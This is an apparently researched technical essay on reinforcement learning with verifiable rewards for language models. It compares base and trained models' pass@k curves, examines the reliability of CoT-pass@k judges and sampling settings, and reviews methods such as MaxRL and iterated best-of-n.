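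Guessing matters much less for programs, because a random program almost never passes a full set of unit tests. Yue and colleagues therefore use their coding results as a check on their mathematical ones. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to math problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for 5 of 6 in AIME 2024 after they excluded one ambiguous case. The sample is small, but it suggests that lucky guesses don't explain most of the base model's rare successes on these benchmarks.

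### Requiring correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think that right answers with flawed reasoning are common enough to distort the whole comparison. Their alternative, CoT-pass@k, counts an answer only if both the final result and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before it) are correct. The estimator is the same, except that c is now the number of answers that meet both conditions. If only one of the 2 correct results in the earlier 10-answer example has sound reasoning, the estimate for k = 3 falls from 53% to 30%.

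The stricter count can change the equivalent n a great deal. Suppose the base model passes a problem 1% of the time and a trained policy passes it 63.4% of the time. The policy is then worth 100 draws from the base model. If only a fifth of the base model's passing answers are sound, but all of the trained policy's are, the policy is worth about 500.

Wen and colleagues also give a reason to expect training to favour sound reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose 20% of the model's chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. The average reward is 0.26, so before GRPO's scaling, the average advantage is +0.64 for sound chains and −0.16 for flawed ones. But this holds only on average, and in their training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time,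 while a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

Reading all the solutions by hand would have taken too long, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model as the judge. It graded each solution several times, and they reported results under three rules, which required one approval, a majority or all of them. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it with a variant of GRPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k as k grew, but on CoT-pass@k the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found sound solutions too, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to a mismatch with the training data, since that benchmark includes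 many physics problems and free-form answers.

### Can a model grade the reasoning?

The conclusion depends on the judge's ability to recognise bad reasoning that ends in a right answer. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by damaging 720 correct solutions in known ways. They gave the original and edited versions to three judges, including the 8-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues used. The table shows the share of solutions each judge accepted by majority.

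| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Original 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle of the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer put in throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

CoT-pass@k sends only solutions with correct final answers to the judge, so the rows with a wrong answer don't affect the score directly, but they help explain it. The two larger judges accepted a wrong answer more often when the reasoning had been altered to agree with it, so they seem to check mainly whether the reasoning and answer agree. In the row that matters for the metric, where one number was changed, no judge's acceptance rate differed measurably from its rate for unedited solutions. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points.

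Changing a number is a mild kind of damage. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each change affected the later steps, and a lenient reader might pass over it as a slip. The judges may be better at spotting reasoning that is missing or makes no sense. Qwen3.6 did reject many correct answers from older models. It approved 61.6% of those from Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues studied, and 94.8% of those from the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. So the average gap between pass@64 and CoT-pass@64 was 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones.

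The gap that Wen and colleagues found on AIME is therefore probably not just noise from the judge, but it is hard to know how much of it comes from unsound reasoning. For newer models, CoT-pass@k adds little to pass@k, either because their reasoning is better or because the judge can't find the errors in it.

A judge can also reach its token limit before giving a verdict. The solution then counts as not approved, which lowers CoT-pass@k even though no fault was found. Gemma 4 ran out of tokens in 33% to 54% of its judgements of the Qwen3.5 solutions to competition problems. In one comparison, with the solving models in thinking mode, counting the unfinished judgements as approvals removed up to 93% of the gap measured with Gemma 4 as the judge.

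### Temperature, prompts and length limits

The base model's success rate also depends on the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, so answers vary more but each is usually less reliable. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A comparison at a single temperature can therefore favour either the base model or the trained policy.

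The right temperature depends on the purpose of the comparison. To measure how much sampling the training saves a user, one should use problems outside the test set to tune the temperature separately for the base model's pass@k and the trained policy's pass@1. To measure how much selection the training supplied, one should sample from the base model at the training temperature, because the run started from that distribution. In their comparison of algorithms, Yue and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.0, but their standard evaluation temperature was 0.6.

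The choice of prompt can also distort the estimate. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, so that the examples wouldn't teach them anything, and report that the answers were often badly formatted or made no sense. Suppose a base model solves a problem half of the time but puts the answer where the checker looks for it in only a tenth of those cases, so its measured success rate is 5%. A trained policy that had learned only the format, and no mathematics, would pass 50% of the time and appear to be worth 13.5 draws from the base model. Measuring the base model with a few worked examples as well would show how much of the gain comes from format.

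A limit on answer length can have an even larger effect, because truncated answers count as wrong. Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit for two small Qwen3.5 models on AIME 2026 from about 16,000 tokens to about 64,000. Pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%, and pass@1 rose from 10.5% to 75.4% for one model and from 16.2% to 84.5% for the other. If a trained policy writes shorter answers than its base, a tight limit makes it look better than it is.

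### What a higher pass@1 is worth to a user

Users who can check answers automatically can achieve a success rate equal to pass@k. For example, a programmer with a complete set of tests can draw 100 programs and keep one that passes. The trained policy saves these users computation, and its equivalent n on a problem measures how much.

Such users may also want several draws from the trained policy, so some researchers train for pass@K directly. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that this multiplies the ordinary gradient for each problem by K(1−p)^(K−1), where p is the current policy's success rate. With K = 8, the factor is 0.06 at p = 0.5 and 7.9 at p = 0.001, so training concentrates on the hard problems. A policy trained this way may have an unimpressive pass@1, so a fair comparison would give it K draws as well.

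Most users have no perfect way to check an answer. Someone who asks for a line of code in an editor usually hasn't written tests for it, and someone who asks a mathematics question usually doesn't know the answer. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of lacking a check on Codex-S, a version of Codex fine-tuned further on correct functions. A single answer solved 37.7% of their problems, and choosing among 100 answers with the unit tests solved 77.5%. The best method that used only the model's own probabilities was to pick the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. It solved 44.5%, about a sixth of the improvement that the tests made possible. Picking by total log-probability could be slightly worse than picking at random. A trained policy that solved 60% of the problems in one draw would be well below the base model's pass@100, but far more useful to anyone without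 tests.

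## What do experiments find when base and trained models get many attempts?

On the first attempt, models trained with RLVR usually solve more problems than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models often catch up and then solve more. When that happens, training must have lowered the success rate on some problems. Selecting among the base model's answers with a perfect check can't explain this result, because such selection never lowers the success rate on any problem.

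### The comparison by Yue and colleagues

Yue and colleagues compared pass@k curves for pairs of models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The trained versions came from the SimpleRLZoo project, which had trained them with GRPO on problems from GSM8K and the MATH training set. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Yue and colleagues tested each pair on six benchmarks, ranging from school problems to AIME 2024. They drew 128 answers per problem on the easier benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME and AMC23, another competition set.

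With one attempt (k = 1), the trained models were ahead. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for strong results on AIME 2024. They led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind as k grew.

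The pattern was much the same for programming. The trained models included Code-R1, trained on 12,000 programming problems over 832 steps, and DeepCoder-14B, which Yue and colleagues describe as the most powerful open RLVR-trained coding model at the time. For visual mathematics, where the problems include diagrams, they trained a Qwen2.5 vision model on geometry and removed the multiple-choice questions from the tests. The original model again solved more problems when both models had many attempts.

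### Why selection alone can't make the curves cross

With a perfect check, running best-of-n k times is as likely to produce a correct answer as drawing nk answers from the base model, so it never does worse than the base model's pass@k. The filtered model does better still, since it always solves any problem the base model can solve at all. Because this holds on every problem, neither method's average pass@k over a benchmark can fall below the base model's.

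In a hypothetical example, a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time. The trained policy is reliable on the first and nearly useless on the second.

| | Success on first problem | Success on second problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 2% | 21.0% | 58.8% | 93.4% |
| Best-of-4 | 87.0% | 7.8% | 47.4% | 77.7% | 99.98% |
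| Filtered model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained policy | 95% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 50.5% | 54.8% |

Best-of-4 and the trained policy are almost indistinguishable by pass@1, but they differ at larger k. Best-of-4 stays ahead of the base model at every k, whereas the trained policy falls behind it before k reaches 10. On the second problem, the trained policy needs 20 answers to match the base model's chance of success with one.

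A gap between the curves also gives a minimum for how many problems the trained model solves less reliably than the base model. On a single problem, the base model's pass@128 can be higher only if training lowered the success rate, and it can be higher by at most 100 points. Apart from sampling error, the base model's 9-point lead on Minerva therefore means that training lowered the success rate on at least 9% of the problems.

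The sampling settings may exaggerate the loss. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. At a temperature of 0.6, these become 97.5% and 2.5%, and the top-p rule removes the second token. The model then can't produce a solution that depends on this token at any k, even though one answer in ten would have contained the token at a temperature of 1.0 without the rule. The settings are the same for both models, but training usually strengthens a model's preferences, so the trained model loses more options.

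Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output had the same entropy as the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. On AMC23 this took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model did slightly better than before at large k but still fell short of the base model, so the sampling settings seem to explain only part of the gap.

The comparison with ideal selection is also limited on test problems, because best-of-n can use the check on any problem, while a trained policy was trained with the check's results only on its training problems. A lower success rate on a new problem may mean that something the policy learned in training carried over badly. Showing whether training falls short of selection where the check was available requires comparing them on the training problems.

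### What happens as training continues

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They tested it on 821 held-out problems from the same collection and on MATH500. Each training step used 128 problems with 8 answers each. The table shows their results for GRPO, in per cent.

| Steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
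|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, by 2.9 points over the whole run, so poor generalization to new problems can't explain all of the loss. By step 450, the run had drawn about 230 answers per training problem. A best-of-230 program would solve roughly two-thirds of these problems, but the trained policy solved 42.5% with a single answer.

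The early part of training helped far more than the later part. On held-out problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Those 300 steps also raised pass@1 on the training problems by 16.4 points, so much of what the model learned late in the run seems to have been specific to those problems.

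Yue and colleagues then compared six algorithms in the same setting: PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. They report that the trained models' pass@1 on the held-back problems was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. Their table of scores implies a wider range, from 41.0 points for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax. They conclude that current algorithms perform similarly and are far from making full use of the base model.

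The similarity is convincing, but the size of the gap depends heavily on when it is measured. The GRPO scores in this comparison are identical to those at step 150. On the training problems, GRPO was 41.1 points below the base model's pass@256 at step 150, but only 24.7 points below at step 450. On the held-back problems, part of the gap comes from the difficulty of learning to solve problems whose answers were never checked during training, and no method of selecting among training answers could guarantee success on those problems.

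The same comparison contains an exception to the pattern. At k = 256 on the held-back problems, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ were slightly ahead of the base model, with 69.2%, 69.2% and 69.7% against 69.1%. All six trained models were ahead on MATH500. These leads amount to a handful of problems at most, so they aren't evidence of new abilities. But they show that pass@1 can rise substantially without a measurable loss of coverage by k = 256.

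### Does the base model already give the trained model's answers?

Showing that trained models are "bounded by" their base models takes more than showing that the base models' average scores overtake theirs as attempts increase. A trained model could stop solving twenty problems and start solving ten others, and the average would show only a net loss. Yue and colleagues therefore listed the problems that each model solved at least once.

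On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a block of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not. Across both sets, the trained model lost eight problems and gained one relative to the base model. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

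A problem's absence from a list is weak evidence that the model can't solve it. If both models had a 0.1% success rate on a problem, there would be a 23% chance that only the base model solved it in 1,024 attempts each. Some of the eight losses may be due to chance in this way, and so may the one gain. The lists do make it unlikely that these training runs taught the model to solve many problems that the base model couldn't solve in a similar number of attempts.

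The distribution of success rates on Minerva supports the same conclusion. After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates around 10% or 20%, as one would expect from selection. But more problems also had a success rate of zero, which selection can't explain.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random, drew 16 answers to each from both models, and calculated the base model's perplexity on every answer. The trained model's answers had perplexities similar to those of the base model's more predictable answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model is highly likely to generate such answers.

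This conclusion is stronger than perplexity can support, because perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer and can hide a single very unlikely step. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has a perplexity of 1.30. If one decisive token had a probability of one in a million under the base model, the perplexity would rise only to about 1.32, yet the base model would need around a million attempts to take that step. The test can show that the trained model's writing style is likely under the base model, but it can't distinguish a solution that the base model produces in ten attempts from one that it practically never produces.

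The worry is realistic because training tends to change a few tokens much more than the rest. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, before and after training, to score the same 2,048 tokens from answers to 32 mathematics prompts. The 5% of tokens about which the base model was most uncertain accounted for half of the total change in log-probability. The changes were therefore concentrated at a few decision points, where an average over the whole answer could easily miss them. The base model had written these tokens itself, so the measurement can't show how often training introduces a step that the base model would hardly ever take.

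The hand check of reasoning is better evidence that the base model's coverage is real. It found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution for nearly all of the problems it rarely solved. The trained model's results were similar, with sound solutions for 23 of its 25 rarely solved problems in GSM8K and 4 of 6 in AIME 2024, so guessing doesn't seem to have favoured the base model.

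In these tests, the trained models rarely solved anything that their base models didn't solve in up to about a thousand attempts. This finding is limited to the runs and sampling budgets tested, and doesn't show what longer training or harder problems would produce. Some of the benchmarks also left little room for gains. The base model already solved 96.2% of MATH500 at k = 256, so training could have raised that figure by at most 3.8 points.

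### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues did find that one kind of training, distillation, raised the whole pass@k curve. In distillation, a model learns to imitate answers written by a stronger model. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, and with Oat-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model was clearly ahead of the base model at every k they tested, while Oat-Zero followed the usual pattern of leading at small k and falling behind at large k.

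The result shows that pass@k at large k can rise above the base model's curve, so that curve isn't the limit for a model of this size. It also fits the view that RLVR has to work with what the current policy samples, whereas distillation can supply solutions from outside. But the experiment isn't a controlled comparison of the two methods, because the distilled model learned from a stronger teacher that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. It doesn't show whether the small model would have learned similar reasoning from its own attempts with a longer or better training run.

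### Later tests and replications

In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* had already reported a trend similar to this crossing, for one instruction-tuned model and two mathematics benchmarks. Yue and colleagues also cite work by Dang and colleagues in which pass@k fell quickly as a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on GSM8K.

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues provide a more substantial replication in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). As a comparison for their own method, they used GRPO to train newer base models, the 1.7-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The GRPO models again lost coverage at large k on AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva. The effect was even stronger when they trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10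 passes, and their pass@k fell far below the base model's as training continued.

Verma ran a much smaller test on Qwen3-14B, with 30 mathematics problems and 64 attempts at each. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points after RLVR, and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Verma calls this decisive for that setup and cancelled a longer training run because of it. But the fall in pass@64 is a difference of one problem, from 20 solved to 19. Even if both models solved a given problem once in 64 attempts on average, there would be a 23% chance that only the base model solved it in 64 attempts.

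The trained model made 640 attempts in total at the ten problems that the base model never solved, and all of them failed. This puts its average success rate on these problems below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. The test therefore offers some evidence against large gains on such problems, and almost no evidence that coverage fell.

Not every study finds a crossing. Wen and colleagues found that a trained model kept its lead on AIME when only answers with sound reasoning counted. Other researchers report that trained models stay ahead at large k even on ordinary pass@k. Loss of coverage is common in short training runs with standard algorithms, but reinforcement learning doesn't always cause it.

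### How pass/fail rewards can reduce coverage

Yue and colleagues suggest that training discovers so little because language models can write so many different texts. Almost any text far from what the base model usually writes is nonsense and fails the check, so training keeps reinforcing familiar answers. This explains why a trained model would gain few new solutions, but not why it would lose old ones.

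Dymetman attributes the loss to the pass/fail reward, which does not favor keeping more than one correct answer. In his toy experiment, where the policy was too limited to represent the filtered model, strong pressure toward correctness left nearly all the probability on one of the nine correct answers. The trained policy's entropy was 0.04 nats, compared with about 2.0 nats for the filtered model, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among seven or eight answers.

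Dymetman also searched the same limited family of policies for the one closest to the filtered model. The best he found differed from it by 0.37 in total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. The collapsed policy differed by about 0.67, but it passed more often than the closer policy, and when the KL penalty is small the objective gives priority to passing.

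The toy experiment has only one question, though, and the collapsed policy passes it almost every time. Losing variety among correct answers doesn't lower pass@k. Coverage falls only if what a model learns on one problem affects what it does on another, which can happen because the model uses the same weights for every problem.

Suppose a model has two methods, A and B, and can't distinguish an easy problem from a hard one. On the easy problem, A always works and B works half of the time. On the hard problem, A never works and B works 5% of the time. A base model that uses each method half of the time solves the easy problem 75% of the time and the hard one 2.5% of the time, for an average pass@1 of 38.75% and an average pass@100 of about 96%. Always using A maximizes the average reward. It raises pass@1 to 50% but lowers pass@100 to 50%, because A never solves the hard problem.

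A model that could tell the problems apart would do better by using A on the easy problem and B on the hard one, but it might not learn to do so. With groups of 8 answers, about 90% of the groups on the easy problem contain both passes and failures, and so push the model toward A. Only 18% of the groups on the hard problem contain a success that could push it toward B. Once the model uses A 90% of the time, only 4% of the hard problem's groups contain such a success, so the push toward B weakens as the model shifts toward A.

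Some evidence suggests that training does affect other problems in this way. Verma's training run also lowered the model's first-attempt accuracy on AIME from 45.8% to 22.2% when the model wrote out long reasoning before answering. These are averages over three or four repetitions, and the drop is far larger than the variation between them. The model scored 46.7% after a second run that used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The two runs also differed in length and numerical precision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA. But the first run shows that training on some mathematics problems can make a model much worse at others, even at k = 1.

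In theory, a KL penalty should help, because among policies that always pass, the filtered model has the smallest penalty. Yue and colleagues tried a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Pass@1 was about the same as without it, and pass@128 was much lower. A coefficient this small gives little reason to preserve variety. Always repeating one of ten equally likely correct answers lowers the objective by only 0.0023. That could explain why the penalty didn't help, but not why coverage got worse. They tested only one coefficient, so the result is weak evidence about stronger penalties.

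Raising the group size from 8 to 32 answers per problem had a more favourable effect. Yue and colleagues found that pass@128 improved slightly, although the base model remained ahead. Each step required more compute with the larger groups, and they stopped this run after 220 steps, before pass@1 had levelled off. Some of the improvement in pass@128 may therefore come from shorter training.

### Training toward the filtered model

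If a pass/fail reward doesn't distinguish between correct policies, one remedy is to train towards the filtered model directly. The usual KL from the policy to the filtered model is infinite if the policy gives wrong answers any probability, as every language model does. Dymetman recommends the KL in the opposite direction, averaged over the filtered model's answers. This KL is finite, and it grows when the policy gives too little probability to an answer that the filtered model gives. Minimising it amounts to fine-tuning on the base model's passing answers, as the first round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning does.

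In Dymetman's toy experiment, the policy in the limited family that was closest to the filtered model by this measure passed only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. The collapsed policy almost always passed. A model that can't represent the filtered model may be unable to both cover all the correct answers and avoid wrong ones.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained language models toward the filtered model using a family of divergences that runs from one direction of KL to the other. According to Dymetman, a co-author, moving toward the direction that rewards coverage gave more diverse answers, and results across the family showed a trade-off between coverage and precision. He also cites work by Li and colleagues in which changing the divergence improved both pass@1 and pass@k, so the trade-off may not be severe in practice.

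### Giving hard problems more weight

Tajwar and colleagues change how training balances easy problems against hard ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate. Their method, MaxRL, is designed to maximise the average logarithm of the success rate, which falls without limit as the success rate on any problem approaches zero. This objective therefore penalises a success rate of zero on one problem much more than moderately low success rates on several.

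The logarithm has a direct connection to pass@k. For a problem with success rate p,

log p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …].

Because each (1−p)^k equals 1 − pass@k, the gradient of log p is the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. With N sampled answers per problem, MaxRL can include roughly the first N terms, so drawing more answers changes the objective and also makes its gradient less noisy.

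MaxRL does this with a small change to GRPO, dividing each answer's advantage by the group's average reward instead of the standard deviation. If 2 of 8 answers pass, the advantages are +3 for a pass and −1 for a failure. If only 1 passes, they are +7 and −1. Groups in which every answer fails still have no effect.

The table shows how strongly each objective weights a problem, relative to ordinary reinforcement learning. The MaxRL column is for groups of 16 answers.

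| Success rate | Average reward | GRPO | MaxRL | Logarithm of success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives equal weight to a problem the model solves 99% of the time and one it solves 1% of the time. Tajwar and colleagues suspect this contributes to the loss of coverage when a dataset contains many very easy problems, though they haven't tested it in detail.

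Training for pass@K at a single value of K, which Thrampoulidis and colleagues analysed, also shifts effort toward hard problems. But the weight it gives a problem falls almost to zero once K attempts usually include a success, so training then does little to make the model more reliable on that problem. MaxRL combines many values of k, including k = 1, and the weight it gives a problem never falls below that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

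Favouring hard problems can lower pass@1 if the model is very limited. In the example with methods A and B, the average logarithm is highest when the model always uses B, which solves the easy problem 50% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time. This raises pass@100 from the base model's 96% to 99.7% but lowers pass@1 from 38.75% to 27.5%.

Tajwar and colleagues didn't see this drawback in their experiments with Qwen3. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1 for both model sizes on all four benchmarks. At large k, it outperformed both GRPO and the base model in 7 of the 8 model-benchmark combinations. A user who could check answers perfectly would need 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples from the MaxRL model than from the GRPO model to get the same coverage.

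In the GSM8K experiment with the small model, MaxRL improved more slowly than GRPO and RLOO at first. It overtook them after about 30 passes through the data and reached a higher pass@1. Its pass@k stayed above the base model's for much of the run. GRPO and RLOO pushed most problems toward a success rate of either 0% or 100%, while MaxRL kept many in between.

They also trained a very small model, with about 3 million parameters, to find paths through mazes. The training set contained a million different mazes, so overfitting to repeated problems wasn't a concern. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze had a higher pass@k than RLOO with 128, at every k they measured. For GRPO and RLOO, pass@k was hardly higher than pass@1 by the end of training, so if the first attempt at a maze failed, further attempts seldom succeeded.

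Ideal selection would keep a trained model ahead of its base at every k, so such a lead doesn't contradict the selection view. Raising a problem's success rate from 0.1% to 1%, for example, lifts pass@100 from 10% to 63% and requires only answers that the base model already gives occasionally. MaxRL's results therefore suggest that much of the coverage lost under GRPO is avoidable, at least for models of up to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems with a pass/fail check.

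## When does training supply more selection than its samples suggest?

Choosing among n answers from the base model can make any answer at most n times as likely. A training run that samples 8 answers per problem can raise an answer's probability by much more than a factor of 8, because after the first update it samples from a policy that has already changed. The possible increase depends on the reward and on how much of what the model learns from one answer applies to others.

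### Repeated selection

If a policy exactly matches best-of-n, choosing the best of m of its answers gives best-of-mn, because each answer is already the best of n. Sessa and colleagues built the repeated version of BOND on this rule. Repeating best-of-n for k rounds is equivalent to best-of-n^k.

Ten rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-4^10, or best-of-1,048,576, which has a KL of 12.9 nats from the base model. The ten rounds take only 40 draws per prompt, while selecting among 40 base-model answers can't produce a KL above log 40, or 3.7 nats. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 40 answers averages 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,048,576 averages 4.9.

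The final policy's KL from the base model is larger than the sum of the KLs from the individual rounds. Each round moves the policy 0.64 nats from its predecessor, so the ten rounds sum to 6.4 nats. But the KL from the base model is an average over the final policy's answers, and nearly all of these are so good that each early round made them almost 4 times as likely. An early round therefore contributes almost log 4, or 1.39 nats, and only the last round contributes as little as 0.64.

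The figure of 40 draws assumes that the model learns each round's distribution exactly. Four draws on one prompt produce a single winner, far too little to learn a distribution from, so the model has to learn from many prompts what winning answers have in common. With 10,000 prompts, the ten rounds take 400,000 draws. In the summarization runs by Sessa and colleagues, each round lasted 1,000 training steps. Imperfect learning slows the compounding but doesn't stop it. If each round were equivalent only to best-of-3, ten rounds would be equivalent to best-of-59,049, or 10.0 nats.

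The reward must also keep separating better answers from worse ones as the policy improves. After nine rounds, half of the policy's answers come from the top 2.6 millionths of the base distribution, and the tenth round helps only if the reward ranks those answers correctly. A reward model trained on comparisons of ordinary answers may rank them badly. Further rounds then select for its errors, and gold scores can fall, as Gao and colleagues measured. Tied rewards also limit how far the policy can move from the base distribution. In the coin example from Beirami and colleagues, the KL can't exceed log 2, however many rounds are run.

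Small rounds are less sensitive to errors in estimated quantiles than direct imitation of a large best-of-n. Best-of-n weights an answer by its quantile raised to the power n − 1, so the effect of an error grows with n. Mistaking a quantile of 0.98 for 0.99 changes the weight by 3% at n = 4, but by a factor of about 25,000 at n = 1,000. Sessa and colleagues estimated quantiles from 16 draws per prompt, far too few to tell 0.98 from 0.99.

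### A pass/fail reward on a single prompt

The multiplication rule also holds for pass/fail rewards if the program breaks ties at random. If the base model gets a question right one time in a million, ten perfectly learned rounds of best-of-4 would raise its success rate to 65%. But the first four draws almost certainly all fail, and four failures don't show which answer is right. Assuming perfect learning therefore means assuming that the model has already found the correct answer.

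If each draw from the base model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N draws is at most Np. With p at one in a million, a run that makes 1,000 attempts at the question has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a correct answer. Until it produces one, the reward gives the policy no direction. If the model learns nothing useful from other prompts, training and best-of-n both need about 1/p draws on average to find the first success, and about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of finding one.

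Training needs to search only once, whereas best-of-n repeats the search each time someone asks the question. For a single isolated question, though, storing the answer would save the same effort.

An algorithm that penalises failures can sometimes find the first success sooner. Suppose the base model gives one wrong answer 99% of the time and the correct answer 0.01% of the time. If training suppresses that wrong answer and the other answers keep their relative probabilities, the correct one becomes about 100 times as likely, and finding it takes about 100 draws instead of 10,000. GRPO wouldn't do this, because it doesn't penalise answers in groups where every answer fails. The penalty also helps little when the failures are spread over a million different answers, since ruling out a few hundred frees almost no probability.

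Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examined whether a better algorithm could avoid this search. They used a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the tilted distribution multiplies the probability of any answer. This is roughly the number of base-model draws needed to find a high-reward answer by chance. "Coverage" can also mean the share of problems solved within many attempts, which is a different quantity.

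Their result covers policies that reweight the base model by the exponential of a weighted sum of d features of the answer. The algorithm may draw answers from any policy of this form, including the base model, and ask for the reward of any answer it has drawn. Foster and colleagues proved that there are problems on which it must either ask for the rewards of at least an eighth as many answers as exist, or make a number of draws at least proportional to the smallest of

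coverage coefficient, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2).

Here rewards differ by at most 1, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The second quantity appears because tilting can multiply an answer's probability by at most e^(1/β), so a strong penalty keeps the coverage coefficient small.

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good answer. An algorithm can either search blindly through the possible feature weights, which takes a number of draws exponential in d, or draw from the base model until the answer appears. Active exploration, which seeks out informative answers, doesn't avoid this sampling. It can greatly reduce the number of rewards needed, which helps when each reward requires a human judgement or a slow proof checker. This matters less in RLVR, where checking an answer often takes much less compute than generating it.

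Foster and colleagues also designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and comes close to the minimum number of draws. In its first phase, it collects rewards only for pairs of sampled answers that differ in ways earlier pairs haven't covered. In its second phase, it collects rewards for a new pair in every round and uses them to improve its estimate of the reward function. But the policy it returns is itself a sampling procedure, and the number of base-model draws it needs to produce one answer can be about as large as the coverage coefficient. On a hard prompt, running this policy therefore takes roughly as much compute as best-of-n.

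### Learning that carries over to other prompts

The limit of about 1/p draws applies to prompts in isolation. But training updates one set of weights on thousands of problems, and what the model learns on easy problems may help with hard ones. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the base model gets each step right with probability 0.5, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The base model then succeeds once in 1,048,576 attempts, so the filtered model is 20 bits (13.9 nats) from the base model. If the training set contained only such problems, about one in 131,000 groups of 8 answers would include a success.

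Suppose the training set also contains two-step problems that use the same kind of step. The base model solves these 25% of the time, and about 90% of groups of 8 contain both passes and failures. Checking only the final answer still rewards correct steps more often than wrong ones, because an answer with a correct first step passes half of the time and one with a wrong first step never passes. Before GRPO's scaling, the average advantage is +0.25 for a correct first step and −0.25 for a wrong one. On the 20-step problem, these averages are about plus and minus one millionth.

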